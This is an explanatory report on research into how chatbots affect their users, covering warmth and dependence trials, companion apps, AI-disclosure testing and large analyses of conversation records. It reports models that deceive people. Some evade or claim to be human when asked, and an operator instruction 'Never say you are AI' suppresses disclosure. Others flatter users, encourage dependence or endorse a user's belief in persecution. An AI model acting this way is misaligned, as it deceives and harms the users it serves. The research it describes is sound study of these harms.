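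In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in AI companionship in the future. Most of these effects peaked at moderate warmth, close to the level the researchers measured in typical models released in 2025. A month of conversations with the warmer versions neither improved nor harmed people's emotional or social health compared with the colder ones.

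The researchers also looked for people who grew sadder about ending conversations while liking the model less, a pattern they interpret as a sign of dependence. They report the result as a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

The warmer versions produced the pattern in 23 of every 100 people, about 4 more than the colder versions. The pattern is based on trends in questionnaire answers and is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

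Comparing chatbot use with another activity can make such results easier to interpret. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days. Afterwards, 40 of 65 people in the word-game group kept playing, while 14 of 65 in the chatbot group kept chatting. The chatbot was therefore less habit-forming than word games for people who hadn't sought out a companion, though people who choose a companion app may respond differently.

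Studies of such people usually lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and again about a year later. People who used it more for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they interacted less with other people. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, but only 37% of participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for the missing answers.

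Evaluators can test how a model behaves toward users without recruiting participants. *CoMPASS* (2026) presents models with long conversations in which a user withdraws from other people and grows almost entirely dependent on the chatbot, and checks whether the model encourages this. The scenarios are deliberately extreme because researchers disagree about whether ordinary companionship with a chatbot is harmful, whereas few would defend a model that encourages total dependence.

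### Whether a system says it is an AI

People may share more or trust advice too readily if they don't know they are talking to a machine. AISI's *RealityTest*, published in June 2026, checks whether models disclose that they are AI when someone tries to find out. AISI collected 3,152 questions in five languages by asking 784 people from 49 countries what they would say in situations such as a customer service chat or a dating app. Earlier tests mostly used questions written by researchers or software.

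Only 31% of people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others asked whether the other party was married, suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether a supposed human would produce one. AISI put the questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models and classified each reply as a disclosure, an evasion or a claim to be human. The distinction between evasions and claims to be human matters because a model that only supplies the recipe has missed the implied question but hasn't lied about being an AI.

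When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Speech is a particular concern because listeners recognise AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time, according to research cited in *RealityTest* (2026). The wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in replies, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. A developer who tests a single phrasing could therefore get a misleading result.

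Companies that build products on these models can also suppress disclosure. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions reduced disclosure rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

Telling users that a reply came from an AI may do little to reduce its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a sycophantic reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it, and the reply changed both groups' judgements about equally. Knowing that they are talking to an AI could still help someone avoid a romance scam or decide not to share their medical history.

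### What conversation records add

Unlike trials, in which researchers choose the topic, the model and the length of use, records of real conversations show what people do when nobody has given them a task. Alongside the trial with MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the cues. An average over all users would hide this group, and a trial of 1,000 people from the general public would include few of them.

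*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could undermine the user's judgement. In some, the model supported a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. User ratings had misled OpenAI in the same way.

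Without a control group, chat records can't show what the model caused. A person who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may have believed it for years, and might have found encouragement elsewhere. The records also end with the chat, so researchers usually can't see whether someone went on to send a message or end a marriage they had discussed. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common over time, but this could reflect a change in the models, in who uses them, or in what people are willing to discuss. Because such conversations are rare, a classifier's false alarms can also distort the count.

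Privacy limits what researchers can do about these gaps. Both teams used automated methods designed to protect users, but following up on a worrying conversation would require identifying the person who had it. The public also mostly depends on companies to study their own records and publish the results.

### Testing harm on people

Testing whether a model harms its users requires real users, whereas a safety team can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. Ethics boards approved the persuasion experiments and participants consented, but some participants probably left with opinions based partly on false claims, and the follow-up showed that the effect could last at least a month. Researchers can reduce this harm by correcting the false claims afterwards, though a correction may not fully reverse the change in opinion.

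Researchers can also reduce the risk to participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked participants to recall fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, according to an earlier version of their paper. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout their trial. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results less informative about the cases that worry people most, such as a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

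No ethics board should let researchers randomly assign vulnerable people to a chatbot they expect to be harmful. Researchers could avoid exposing anyone to additional harm by recruiting people who already use a chatbot heavily and randomly offering some of them a change that might help, such as a less sycophantic version or a daily limit. If those people became less lonely than the others, that would be good evidence that the original product had been contributing to their loneliness. An ordinary trial would also reveal little about rare outcomes. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case.
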